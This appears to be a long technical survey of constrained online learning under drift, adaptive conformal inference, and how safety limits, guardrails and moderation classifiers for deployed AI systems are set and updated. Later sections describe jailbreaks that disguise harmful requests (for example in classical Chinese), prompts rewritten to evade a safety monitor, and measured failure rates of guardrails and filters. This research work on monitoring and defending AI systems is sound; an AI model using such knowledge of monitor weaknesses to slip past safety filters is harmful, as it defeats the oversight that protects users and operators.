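Discarding data helps because old observations can hide a change. Suppose a policy costs 0.2 per episode for 900 episodes, against a limit of 0.5, and then its cost jumps to 0.8. An agent that averages all its data needs another 900 episodes before the average reaches 0.5, for a total violation of 270. If it discards its data every 100 episodes, old observations can keep the average below 0.5 for at most 50 episodes after the jump, for a total violation of at most 15.

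The drawback is that the agent has to learn everything again after each restart. A rough calculation shows how to balance the two effects. Learning costs about $\sqrt{W}$ per block of $W$ episodes, or $T/\sqrt{W}$ in total. Outdated data costs at most about $WB$ in total, because each episode's estimates can be wrong by as much as the environment has changed within the block. The two costs are equal at

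$$W = (T/B)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{where each is } T^{2/3}B^{1/3}.$$

For a million episodes and $B = 1$, the agent should restart every 10,000 episodes, which gives a total regret of about 10,000. If nothing ever changes, an agent that never restarts would have regret of about $\sqrt{T} = 1{,}000$, so unnecessary restarts make regret ten times as high.

When every episode has some policy with a Slater margin of $\rho$, Ding and Lavaei's bounds on regret and net violation both have this form, divided by $\rho$. Without a margin, the agent must know how much the costs and transitions vary within each block, for example from a demand forecast. Both bounds are then of order $T^{3/4}$, though the operator can lower the regret bound to order $T^{2/3}$ by letting the violation bound rise to order $T^{5/6}$.

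The other factors are large even in small problems. With five states, three actions, five steps, a margin of 1 and a total budget of 1, the bound for a million episodes is about 2.4 million before constants and logarithms. The agent could lose at most 5 million however it behaved.

### What to keep after a restart

The data an agent discards may include what it learned about dangerous actions. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) notes that an agent that must never break a limit must also never forget safety-critical behavior.

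*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) proposes restarts that discard less of what the agent has learned. An ordinary restart sets every value estimate to the highest possible value, so the agent tries everything again. A *partial restart* raises each estimate only by the most that the true value could have changed, given the variation budget. An *adaptive restart* waits until recent rewards are low enough that learning again should increase total reward over the time remaining. A third version resets only some of the estimates. In two test environments, these methods reduced dynamic regret by 74% and 91% compared with scheduled full restarts.

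These tests had no safety limits. An adaptive restart that monitors only rewards would miss a limit that tightens while rewards stay the same, so a safe version would also have to monitor costs.

### When the variation budget is unknown

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that estimates the value of each action without modeling the transitions, which saves memory and computation. The method restarts on a schedule, adds a bonus for possible drift and uses a slightly stricter limit than the real one. When the drift budget $B$ is known, regret is of order $T^{4/5}B^{1/3}$ and the expected net violation is zero.

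If $B$ is unknown, the method uses a *double restart*. An outer algorithm divides the deployment into epochs of $T^{5/9}$ episodes, or about 2,150 if the deployment lasts a million episodes. In each epoch it picks a guess for $B$ from a short list and runs a new copy of the inner algorithm, which has its own restarts. Guesses that do well are more likely to be picked in later epochs.

The score for a guess has to reflect both reward and safety. Wei and colleagues count an epoch's reward only if the epoch met the limit, and always add a small amount that increases with how safe the epoch was, so that a tiny violation scores higher than a huge one. This raises the regret bound to order $T^{8/9}$.

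The guarantee covers only net violation and applies only to very long deployments. For the small CMDP above, with a known budget of 1 and a margin of 1, the theorem requires more than $10^{50}$ episodes. In a simulated grid world, the known-budget algorithm met the constraint despite the drift while two baselines failed, so the method can work with far fewer episodes than the theorem requires.

### Temporary disturbances and permanent changes

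Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, measure drift by *corruption*, $C$, which is the sum of each episode's distance from the fixed rewards and costs that best fit the whole deployment. Regret and cumulative violation are both of order $\sqrt{T} + C$, and the result doesn't require a Slater margin. The comparator only has to obey the limits on average. These bounds don't contradict the impossibility result, because $C$ grows in proportion to $T$ in its counterexample.

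If $C$ is known, the algorithm widens its uncertainty range for each cost by $C/N$ plus a smaller term, $C/T$, because corruption can have shifted the average cost by up to $C/N$ after $N$ visits to a state and action. It then uses the lowest plausible cost. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) explains this step as a trade-off, since the permitted set must be large enough to include the best safe choice but not so large that violations add up. If $C$ is unknown, an outer algorithm chooses among copies that use different guesses of $C$, as in the double restart.

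Corruption and variation can differ greatly. Suppose that over 10,000 episodes only one action's cost changes, and that its normal value is 0.2. The last two columns show $\sqrt{T}+C$ and the rough restart calculation, $T^{2/3}B^{1/3}$, without constants.

| Change in cost | Corruption | Variation | $\sqrt{T}+C$ | $T^{2/3}B^{1/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 0.8 halfway through and stays there | 3,000 | 0.6 | 3,100 | 390 |
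| Rises to 0.8 in 100 isolated episodes | 60 | 120 | 160 | 2,300 |

Restarts suit rare, permanent changes, such as a new policy from the operator, while the corruption approach suits brief disturbances after which the old data is valid again. The two totals use different comparators, so they can be compared only approximately. Stradi and colleagues' method also requires fixed transitions, whereas the restart methods allow them to drift.

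### Safety over an episode and at each step

All the bounds since the database example concern the expected total cost of an episode. Even if a policy keeps the total within its limit in every episode, individual steps may be unsafe. With ten steps and a total limit of 5, a policy can incur a cost of 1 in five steps and 0 in the others. Under a limit of 0.5 per step, the same policy exceeds the limit by 0.5 in each of those five steps, a total violation of 2.5 per episode.

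An expected cost also averages over chance. The algorithm in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) starts from a policy known to be safe, which lets it keep the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability. Before each episode, it randomly picks either this baseline or a new policy to explore. Suppose the limit is 5, the baseline costs 2 and the cautious estimate of the new policy's cost is 8. The algorithm may then use each policy half the time, for an expected cost of 5. But in half of these episodes, the agent follows a policy whose expected cost may be 8.

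A baseline with a small margin $\rho_0$ allows little exploration. The algorithm therefore first searches for a policy with at least half the largest possible margin $\rho$, and uses it as the new baseline. Regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{\rho_0\,\rho},$$

and Zuo and Stradi prove that this is the best possible dependence on $T$ and the two margins, up to logarithmic factors. For a million episodes with $\rho_0 = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.5$, it comes to about 2,200, compared with 100,000 for keeping the original baseline. Only the losses may drift. The costs come from a fixed distribution and the transitions are fixed. If the limits could tighten, the baseline might lose its margin and the guarantee would no longer hold.

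Zuo and colleagues bound the cumulative violation over individual steps, using an algorithm that needs no known safe policy. The algorithm treats an action as possibly safe until it can conclude from the data that the action's cost is too high or that the action has led to a state with no safe action. Regret and cumulative violation are at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. If every unsafe cost exceeds the limit by at least a fixed gap, the violation bound grows only as a power of $\log T$. For the small CMDP and a million episodes, the leading terms give a violation of about 21,000 in general and 2,600 with a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

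The agent still has to discover the dead ends by entering them. For the database update, Zuo and colleagues' measure of difficulty is

$$\frac{1}{0.1}\left(\frac{1}{0.1^2} + \frac{1}{0.2^2}\right) = 1{,}250.$$

The two terms in parentheses reflect how far rolling back and finishing exceed the limit, and the factor in front reflects how rarely the update gets stuck. The agent therefore needs on the order of 1,250 starts, about 125 of which get stuck, to establish that starting is unsafe. If only one update in a thousand got stuck, it would need about 125,000 starts.

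This analysis assumes that the costs, limit and transitions stay the same from one episode to the next. If the cost of rolling back later falls to 0.4, starting the update becomes safe. But an agent that has ruled out starting never gets stuck again, so it can't observe the lower cost. A restart would let it find out, but if the cost hasn't fallen, the agent has to repeat the violations to learn that.

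## What if the system sees the boundary only through noisy, partial or late signals?

The projection and margin methods need the whole constraint function after each round. Deployed systems often get less, such as a meter reading, an incident report, or a complaint that arrives a week later. Suppose the agent plays 0.5 in a round with a limit of 0.4. The table lists what the agent might find out, roughly from most to least informative, and what it can do with that information if some action is safe in every round.

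| Feedback | What the agent learns | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Whole constraint function | Everything up to 0.4 was safe | All the methods so far apply |
| Value and slope at the action | It was 0.1 too high, and lower is safer | Penalty methods keep regret and cumulative violation near $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Exact value | It was 0.1 too high | The learner must also estimate the slope |
| Noisy value | It was roughly 0.1 too high | Budget violation stays near $\sqrt{T}$, but cumulative violation doesn't |
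| Yes or no | It was unsafe | The number of unsafe rounds has a cap if one number controls safety |

### Values without slopes, and answers without values

A learner that sees only a value must experiment to find which direction is safer. It can flip a coin to choose an action slightly above or slightly below the intended one, then divide the value it sees by the size of the step, and flip the sign if it stepped down. In the example, a step of 0.01 gives an estimate of 11 or −9. These average to the true slope, 1, but each estimate is off by 10.

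With this noise, guarantees that hold with higher confidence allow more regret. Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, study how regret grows for strongly convex losses as the permitted failure probability $p$ shrinks. With noisy gradients, the extra regret grows like $\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$. With loss values alone, it grows like $\log(1/p)$ for every algorithm. For a failure probability of one in a million, the two factors are 3.7 and 13.8.

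A yes-or-no report can be enough when a single number controls safety. An agent can start at full autonomy, lower its level by $\eta$ after every unsafe round and never raise it. Its level would reach zero after at most $1/\eta$ unsafe rounds. The level never ends up more than $\eta$ below the best common safe action, because a round at or below that action can't be unsafe. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, both the number of unsafe rounds and the regret are at most $\sqrt{T}$. On the five repeating limits from the earlier sections, with $T = 10{,}000$, the agent has 60 unsafe rounds and then stays at 0.4.

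But the reports have to be correct. If one safe round in a hundred sets off a false alarm, the agent in this example will fall from 0.4 to zero after 40 false alarms, or about 4,000 rounds.

### Why noise rules out a bound on cumulative violation

Aggarwal proves that noisy constraint values can make it impossible to keep both regret and cumulative violation sublinear. The proof uses two situations that look the same to the learner. In the autonomy example, they could be:

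- The limit is always 0.5, but the meter reads 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, depending on a coin flip.
- The meter is exact, but a coin flip sets each round's limit to 0.3 or 0.7.

Whether the limit is fixed or moving, an agent at level $x$ reads $x - 0.5$ plus or minus 0.2, with equal probability, so any algorithm behaves the same way in both situations. With the fixed limit, the agent should play 0.5, and playing 0.3 falls 0.2 short of that in every round. With the moving limit, playing 0.5 exceeds the limit by 0.2 in half of all rounds, an average violation of 0.1.

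The best compromise, about 0.43, gives a regret of 0.067 per round in the first situation and a violation of 0.067 per round in the second. Over 10,000 rounds, every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at least 667 in the first situation or an expected violation of at least 667 in the second.

Budget violation, the largest overspend over any consecutive rounds, avoids this problem. An agent that plays 0.5 under the moving limit has constraint values of +0.2 and −0.2, which cancel on average, so its largest overspend is only of order $\sqrt{T}$. Playing 0.5 therefore works in both situations.

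The argument relies on the learner not having the distribution of the meter's errors. Aggarwal shows that even if the learner is told that the errors are normally distributed with a given spread, regret and cumulative violation can't both stay below order $T(\log\log T/\log T)^2$. For a million rounds this is about 36,000, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$. The highest action that is always safe depends on the lowest value of the limit, and noise makes that minimum hard to estimate. Two distributions of limits can have the same mean, variance and many higher moments but different minimums, and telling them apart takes an enormous number of readings.

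### Keeping a budget with a noisy meter

For budget violation, Aggarwal gives the Ledger algorithm, which has expected regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and expected budget violation of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. It needs a common safe action but no Slater margin. Like the penalty methods, it gives the constraint a weight that grows exponentially with a running balance, but the balance works differently.

The earlier methods add up the positive parts of the constraint values, so noise can register as violation. If an agent sits exactly at its limit and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.1, their positive parts average about 0.04. After 10,000 rounds the total would be 400, although the agent never broke the limit. Ledger adds the signed readings instead, so that errors cancel, and resets the balance to zero whenever it turns negative, so that an early surplus can't offset a later overrun.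 It also clips extreme readings and subtracts a small amount from the balance each round to keep the weights stable.

With $G$, $D$ and the noise level all equal to 1, the explicit bound on budget violation is about 130,000 after a million rounds, or 0.13 per round. After 10,000 rounds, the bound exceeds 10,000, which is no better than assuming the worst violation in every round.

An algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ cannot avoid the logarithm in Ledger's bound. To keep the budget violation lower, the learner has to react to small signs of overspending, some of which are only noise. At the same noise level, any algorithm that guarantees an expected budget violation of at most 1,000 over a million rounds has an expected regret of at least about 4,600 in some cases. If the violation guarantee stays at $\sqrt{T}$ as $T$ grows, this minimum regret grows in proportion to $T$.

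### From averages to a single run

Ledger's bounds hold only on average over the noise, whereas the bounds for the penalty methods with exact feedback hold for every run because those methods make no random choices.

For limits drawn at random from a fixed distribution, Zhang and colleagues bound regret and net violation with probability at least $1-p$. With one limit and a Slater margin $\rho$, the violation bound is of order

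$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho\,p} + \sqrt{T\log(1/p)}.$$

The factor $1/p$ comes from Markov's inequality, under which a nonnegative quantity exceeds $1/p$ times its average with probability at most $p$. For a million rounds and a margin of 0.4, the first term is 25,000 at a failure probability of 10% and 250,000 at 1%. At 0.1%, it is 2.5 million, which exceeds the largest possible violation if each constraint value is at most 1. Yu and colleagues' bound of order $\sqrt{T}\log(T/p)$ is much stronger, at about 18,000 for 1% and 21,000 for 0.1%, and requires no margin. Neither result covers noisy readings of limits that drift arbitrarily.

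If the constraint is fixed, a learner can keep every round safe with high probability despite noise. Aggarwal cites several methods that do this by starting from an action with a known safety margin and exploring cautiously. Repeated readings make estimates of the constraint more precise, but old readings go out of date when the constraint moves.

Even slow drift can require a large safety margin when readings are noisy. Suppose each reading of the limit is off by about 0.1 and the limit can move by 0.0001 per round. The average of the last $n$ readings has a random error of about $0.1/\sqrt{n}$ and can be out of date by up to $0.0001n$. At $n = 100$, both are 0.01. The agent then needs a margin of several hundredths to be safe with high confidence, whereas with exact readings it would need only 0.0001.

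### Adaptive conformal inference

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's single prediction into a set of outcomes that should contain the truth with a chosen frequency. For example, a robot could predict all the places a pedestrian might be in one second and plan a path that avoids them. The method scores each possible outcome by how far it is from the model's prediction, and the set contains every outcome whose score is at most a threshold $q_t$.

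The standard method sets the threshold from past scores, which works if new data resemble old data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption and use only reports of whether each set missed the truth. Let $e_t$ be 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and let $\alpha$ be the target error rate. In its simplest form, the update is

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha).$$

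With a target of 10%, a miss raises the threshold by $0.9\eta$ and a success lowers it by $0.1\eta$.

Suppose all scores lie between 0 and $B$ and the first threshold does too. Once the threshold reaches $B$, the set contains every outcome, so the next round can't be a miss and the threshold falls. Once it drops below 0, the set is empty, so the next round must be a miss and the threshold rises. It therefore never moves more than $B + \eta$ from its starting point. Adding up all the updates gives

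$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - \alpha) = \frac{q_{T+1} - q_1}{\eta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{B+\eta}{\eta\,T}.$$

The proof says nothing about where the data come from, so the bound holds under arbitrary drift.

The original version applies the same kind of update to the nominal error level, from which it calculates the threshold. With Gibbs and Candès's target of 10% and step size of 0.005, the gap between the observed error rate and the target is at most $181/T$ after $T$ rounds, or 0.018 after 10,000. The gap can be this large only when there are too few errors. The number of errors can exceed 10% of the rounds by at most 21, however long the system runs.

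Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four on which a fixed error level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, the adaptive method's error rate over two-year windows stayed within the range expected if errors occurred independently with a 10% chance each day.

The agent in the autonomy example can use the same rule, raising its level by $\eta\alpha$ after a safe round and lowering it by $\eta(1-\alpha)$ after an unsafe one. The agent that never raises its level is the special case $\alpha = 0$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.05$, the level starts at 0.5 and the five limits repeat for 10,000 rounds. The agent then breaks its limit in rounds 2, 4, 9 and 14 and in every tenth round after that, 1,002 times in total. The later violations are 0.015 each, and the total violation is about 15.

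This agent could have had at most 1,010 unsafe rounds however the limits moved, as long as zero autonomy is always safe. But the rule doesn't limit the size of a violation, and it isn't designed to lower the loss. Here the agent's loss is slightly higher than if it had always played 0.4, which would have been safe in every round.

### Hitting the target with useless predictions

A predictor can achieve a 10% error rate without learning anything. The "Trivial Predictor", a baseline in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026), outputs a set containing every outcome for nine rounds and an empty set in the tenth. Its error rate is exactly 10% at the end of each ten-round cycle, whatever the data. The equivalent agent would operate with zero autonomy for nine rounds and then full autonomy for one.

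Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, therefore calculate how far the probability of a correct set, given everything seen so far, is from the target in each round, then add up these distances. For the useless predictor, the distance is 0.1 in nine rounds out of ten and 0.9 in the other, so the total grows in proportion to $T$.

Their own method recalculates the threshold from recent data and restarts when it detects drift, meaning a stretch of rounds with many more or fewer errors than chance would explain. If the data are independent and their distribution changes abruptly $N$ times, the total distance is of order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no method of this kind can do better. With nine changes in a million rounds, this is about 3,200, an average of 0.003 per round.

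The constants in the proof are too conservative for practical use. With a 10% target, even an unbroken run of misses could not trigger the drift test in the first 17,000 rounds, although the method would still update its threshold at scheduled times.

In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) examine what is lost by protecting against arbitrary drift when the data turn out to be stable. They point out that even a perfect predictor's error count varies by chance. With a 10% target and a million rounds, the count has a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size keeps the count within a constant of the target, but to do so it has to keep moving its threshold even after finding the right one.

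Gui and colleagues use the standard threshold based on past scores unless the next outcome could push the error count outside a permitted range, in which case the method outputs every possible outcome or none. If the permitted range grows like $T^{1-\beta}$ over $T$ rounds, the expected number of rounds in which the actual outcome is in the method's set or an ideal predictor's set, but not both, is of order $T^{\max\{1/2,\,\beta\}}$, which is the best possible. For adaptive conformal inference with step sizes that give the same range, it is of order $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$. With $\beta = 1/2$ and a million rounds, these rates are 1,000 and about 31,600, ignoring constant factors.

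Outputting an empty set deliberately causes an error to bring the error rate back up to its target, which makes no sense for a safety limit. An operator can instead cap only the errors above the target. Gui and colleagues' result for unequal limits implies that the penalty then stays at order $\sqrt{T}$, however tight the cap.

Other successors keep the adversarial setting. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adapts the step size and gives guarantees over shorter periods. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) aims for the right average error rate with the smallest possible sets, since no useful guarantee for a single round can hold on arbitrary data.

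### Late reports

If all of these signals arrive $d$ rounds late, the operator can run $d+1$ copies of a learner that take turns, so that each copy receives its signal before it acts again. Each copy faces $T/(d+1)$ rounds with the same common safe action. If its regret and violation are of order $\sqrt{T/(d+1)}$, the totals over all copies are of order $\sqrt{(d+1)T}$. A delay of 99 rounds makes both bounds ten times as large. The margin method needs a margin of $(d+1)\delta$ instead of $\delta$.

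Adaptive conformal inference already assumes that the true outcome becomes known only after the prediction. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies it to control systems in which that outcome appears one step later.

Longer delays add few errors. Once the autonomy agent's level falls to zero, it makes no new errors, but up to $d$ earlier ones may still be unreported. With a 10% target, the delay therefore adds at most $0.9d$ unsafe rounds over the whole deployment. In the 10,000-round example, a delay of 100 rounds raises the maximum from 1,010 to 1,100. But the extra errors can all occur in a row, right after the limit falls.

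### Monitoring prompts with few labels

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a monitor that never finds out whether its own predictions were right. In each round, it either outputs a set of possible labels or asks a person or a stronger model for the correct one. It asks at random in a fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of rounds and uses each answer to score all the thresholds it might have used. With $M$ thresholds, the expected share of rounds in which it outputs a set containing the correct label is at least

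$$\beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln M}+1}{T^{1/3}},$$

where the operator chooses $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ leads to larger sets.

They tested it as a safety monitor for prompts to language models. A small classifier sorted each prompt into one safe category or one of 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 79% on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 59% on 6,404 prompts rewritten to evade detection. On the rewritten prompts, with $\beta = 0.75$ and 64 thresholds, the monitor gave a set that included the correct category in 72% of rounds, and the sets contained about three categories on average. The 72% figure counts each request for a label as a failure. The monitor requested a label in about 5% of rounds, so the sets it gave included the correct category about 76% of the time.

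The guarantee for this test is much weaker, at 48%. The version that holds with 95% probability is below zero, and would be only 62% even after a million rounds. A set of three categories may also include both the safe category and a risk, in which case it does not settle the decision about the prompt.

### Deciding when a language model should answer

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tests systems that release a language model's output only if a confidence score is high enough. The experiments use six open-weight models on eight datasets for extracting information, answering questions and classifying text. When the data changed over time, a fixed threshold missed the error target in 15 of 25 configurations and adaptive conformal inference missed it in one. When the system moved to a different dataset, both missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 cases.

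This is partly because the target was very demanding. The models' error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%. To bring the error rate of the remaining outputs down to 10%, a system would have to withhold at least a third of its outputs in the easiest case and 82% in the hardest, even if every withheld output were wrong.

The adaptive rule, as Kotte prints it, also has the wrong sign, so it raises the required confidence when errors are below the target and lowers it when they are above. If the code does the same, neither result is a fair test of adaptive conformal inference.

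Kotte proves that if a system learns about errors only in the outputs it releases, no rule can guarantee their error rate under arbitrary drift, except releasing nothing. Earlier successes don't show that the next output will be correct, and the system never learns whether the outputs it withheld were correct. A monitor that also saw the correct answers for withheld outputs met the target error rate in all 16 transfers. On data where the target was achievable, it released 65–97% of outputs.

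## How do the safety limits of deployed AI systems change, and what do current methods do about it?

An AI system can end up outside its limits without changing. Lawmakers or the developer may tighten the rules, users may find a new kind of misuse, or an operator may connect the system to new tools. These causes differ mostly in how much warning they give.

### Where the changes come from

New laws give providers the longest warning that a safety limit will change. The European Union now bans AI "nudification", which means generating fake nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to global outrage over such images from the chatbot Grok. Lawmakers reached a provisional agreement in May 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification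 tools* (2026), the EU signed the regulation on 8 July and published it on 24 July. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December. Providers had 131 days after publication to comply.

The ban took effect on a fixed date, but its limit was still imprecise. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban also covers systems that reach the market without reasonable safety measures against such images. The Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines the day the ban took effect, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 8 January 2027.

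The same regulation loosened other limits. It postponed duties for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months, nine days before the first of them would have applied. It also extended the deadline for adding machine-readable marks to AI-generated content to 2 December for systems that were on the market before 2 August (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Two otherwise identical systems could therefore face different limits for four months.

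A developer that revises its own policy can choose when the change happens. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested classifiers on a 2022 moderation dataset using its internal policies, and adapted one of those policies to account for later changes.

New kinds of misuse usually come without warning. The security company Sangfor sells a *guardrail*, a small model that screens the prompts and replies of a larger one. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guardrail needed updates for 15 new threats between April and June 2026. Some were *jailbreaks*, which disguise a familiar harmful request in a new form, such as classical Chinese. Others were harmful topics missing from the training data, such as help with gambling.

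A jailbreak can move the safe set without changing any written rule. The safe set consists of actions, such as the guardrail's settings, and settings that kept harm within the limit on last month's prompts may not do so on this month's.

New tools and surroundings can also change a deployed system's safety limits. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that authorities issued urgent safety guidance in March 2026 after OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, spread rapidly. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a medical example in which diabetes controllers violated safety constraints on simulated patients not included in their training.

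### The theory's terms in an AI system

A round can be one request, one day or one release. The other terms depend on what the operator can adjust.

| | Model weights | Filter threshold | Agent's permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Values of all the weights | Risk score above which the filter blocks | Tools the agent may use, and when it must ask |
| Loss | Poor or refused answers to harmless requests | Share of harmless requests blocked | Work left undone or waiting for approval |
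| Constraint | Average harm of the replies, minus the permitted level | Share of harmful requests let through, minus the permitted level | Harm from the agent's actions, minus the permitted level |
| Feedback | Ratings of sampled replies | Reports of harmful content that got through | Logs and incident reports |
| How to change it | Retrain and release | Change one number | Change the settings |

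The filter threshold fits the theory best. A higher threshold never blocks more, so the safe thresholds run from zero up to some limit $c_t$, as in the autonomy example. If reports of harmful content are complete and include the risk scores, the operator can calculate how low the threshold should have been. If there is also a cap on how steeply harm rises with the threshold, never exceeding the lowest limit seen so far would keep the total violation below a constant.

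A good jailbreak gets a low risk score, so the safe threshold may be close to zero, where the filter blocks almost everything. In that case, adjusting the threshold no longer helps, and the operator needs a better filter.

### What it costs to stay the same

Suppose an agent stays at autonomy level 0.6, and after round 1,000 the limit falls permanently from 0.7 to 0.4. The agent then exceeds it by 0.2 in every round. Its total violation is 1,800 after 10,000 rounds and 199,800 after a million. In general, if a frozen system violates a new limit by $v$ per round from round $\tau$ onward, its total violation after $T$ rounds is about $v(T-\tau)$, which grows linearly with $T$.

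Testing before release can't prevent violations when the limit later falls, unless the developer picks an action that also satisfies every future limit. If the limit rises instead, a frozen system stays safe, but its dynamic regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Now suppose the operator needs $d$ rounds to notice a change and release an update, and the change comes with $n$ rounds of warning. If the update works, the total violation from that change is at most

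$$v \cdot \max\{0,\; d-n\}.$$

Any provider that could update its system within 131 days could avoid violating the nudification ban. A new jailbreak comes with no notice ($n = 0$), so the violation is proportional to the update time.

### Constrained training sets the limit in advance

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model to give replies that people prefer. Dai and colleagues' *Safe RLHF* adds a constraint. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes its main steps:

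1. Collect comparisons of pairs of replies, for both helpfulness and harm.
2. Train a reward model $r$ on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model $c$ on the harm comparisons.
3. Train the language model to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold $b$, often 0.

The third step uses a penalty weight $\lambda$ and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - b\big),$$

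where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the model's reply. As in the earlier primal-dual methods, the weight rises when the average cost is above $b$ and falls when it is below, but here the rounds are batches of training data and the limit stays fixed. After release, no weight $\lambda$ remains to react to new violations.

The constraint applies only to the average cost, so harmless replies can offset harmful ones. If 1% of replies have a cost of 5 and the rest have a cost of −0.1, the average is about −0.05 and the model passes. The threshold may also depend on the starting model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a threshold of −4 for a Llama model, which already had a low average cost, and 0.8 for a Qwen model.

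*Stepwise alignment* splits the third step in two. RLHF normally also penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior $\pi_0$, with some strength $\beta$. The best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta} = \big[\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}\big]\,e^{-\lambda c/\beta}.$$

The bracketed term is the result of training for helpfulness alone, up to a constant for each prompt. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first and then for safety. If the limit tightens later, the developer only has to repeat the second step with a larger $\lambda$, but must still train and release a new model.

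*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing weight with a fixed penalty that applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the threshold. It too sets the threshold before training.

### Classifiers that read the current policy

Developers can avoid retraining by giving the system its rules as text. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) trained language models to follow safety settings in their instructions. Newer methods often leave the main model unchanged and give the policy to a guardrail. With *SingGuard* (2026), for example, an operator can narrow, widen or replace the rules while the system is running. Updating the system for a new law or a revised company policy then takes only as long as writing and checking the new text.

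A guardrail that is given a written policy still has to apply it correctly. OpenAI gave its gpt-oss-safeguard models several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if the model's answer was right under every policy. The larger safeguard model succeeded in 46.3% of cases, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, which is a much bigger model.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 1,000 conversations at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, each policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites the policy in invented concepts that the model can't know from training. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model identified exactly the rules the conversation broke.

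| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

The standard is strict because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong, and the average case has five to seven violations. An operator who only needs to know whether to block a conversation may get better results. The third level is also harder than most real policy changes. The second level is more typical because real rules often have exceptions, such as consent in the nudification ban. Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

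Checking one rule at a time helps the smaller model a great deal, but requires a separate check for every rule. Speed is a problem even without these separate checks. *LPG* (2026) found that guardrails with explicit step-by-step reasoning run more than ten times slower. OpenAI says its models need a lot of time and computing power, and has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still do better. TechInformed reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power in some launches.

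For agents, *Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges the rules in an editable tree, so that its model first finds the applicable policy and then judges the case. On 7,033 test cases, its safety accuracy was 93.7%, and the whole process took 240 milliseconds on average. In an agent framework, its permission gate took 1.33 seconds to review each task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a language-model judge, and no violations were observed getting past either.

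In one test, *BabelSafe* (2026) found no sign that a guardrail forgot old rules after learning new ones. The guardrail learned some rules in a first training stage and others in a second, and it also read the relevant rules at run time. Its scores on the two groups of rules were almost identical, but when judging replies, it caught only about half of the violations in either group.

### Guardrails updated from new cases

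A written policy doesn't help much if the guardrail fails to recognize a disguised request. Sangfor's system retrains the guardrail for each new threat:

1. Staff confirm the threat and collect at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.
3. The system keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones to preserve existing skills.
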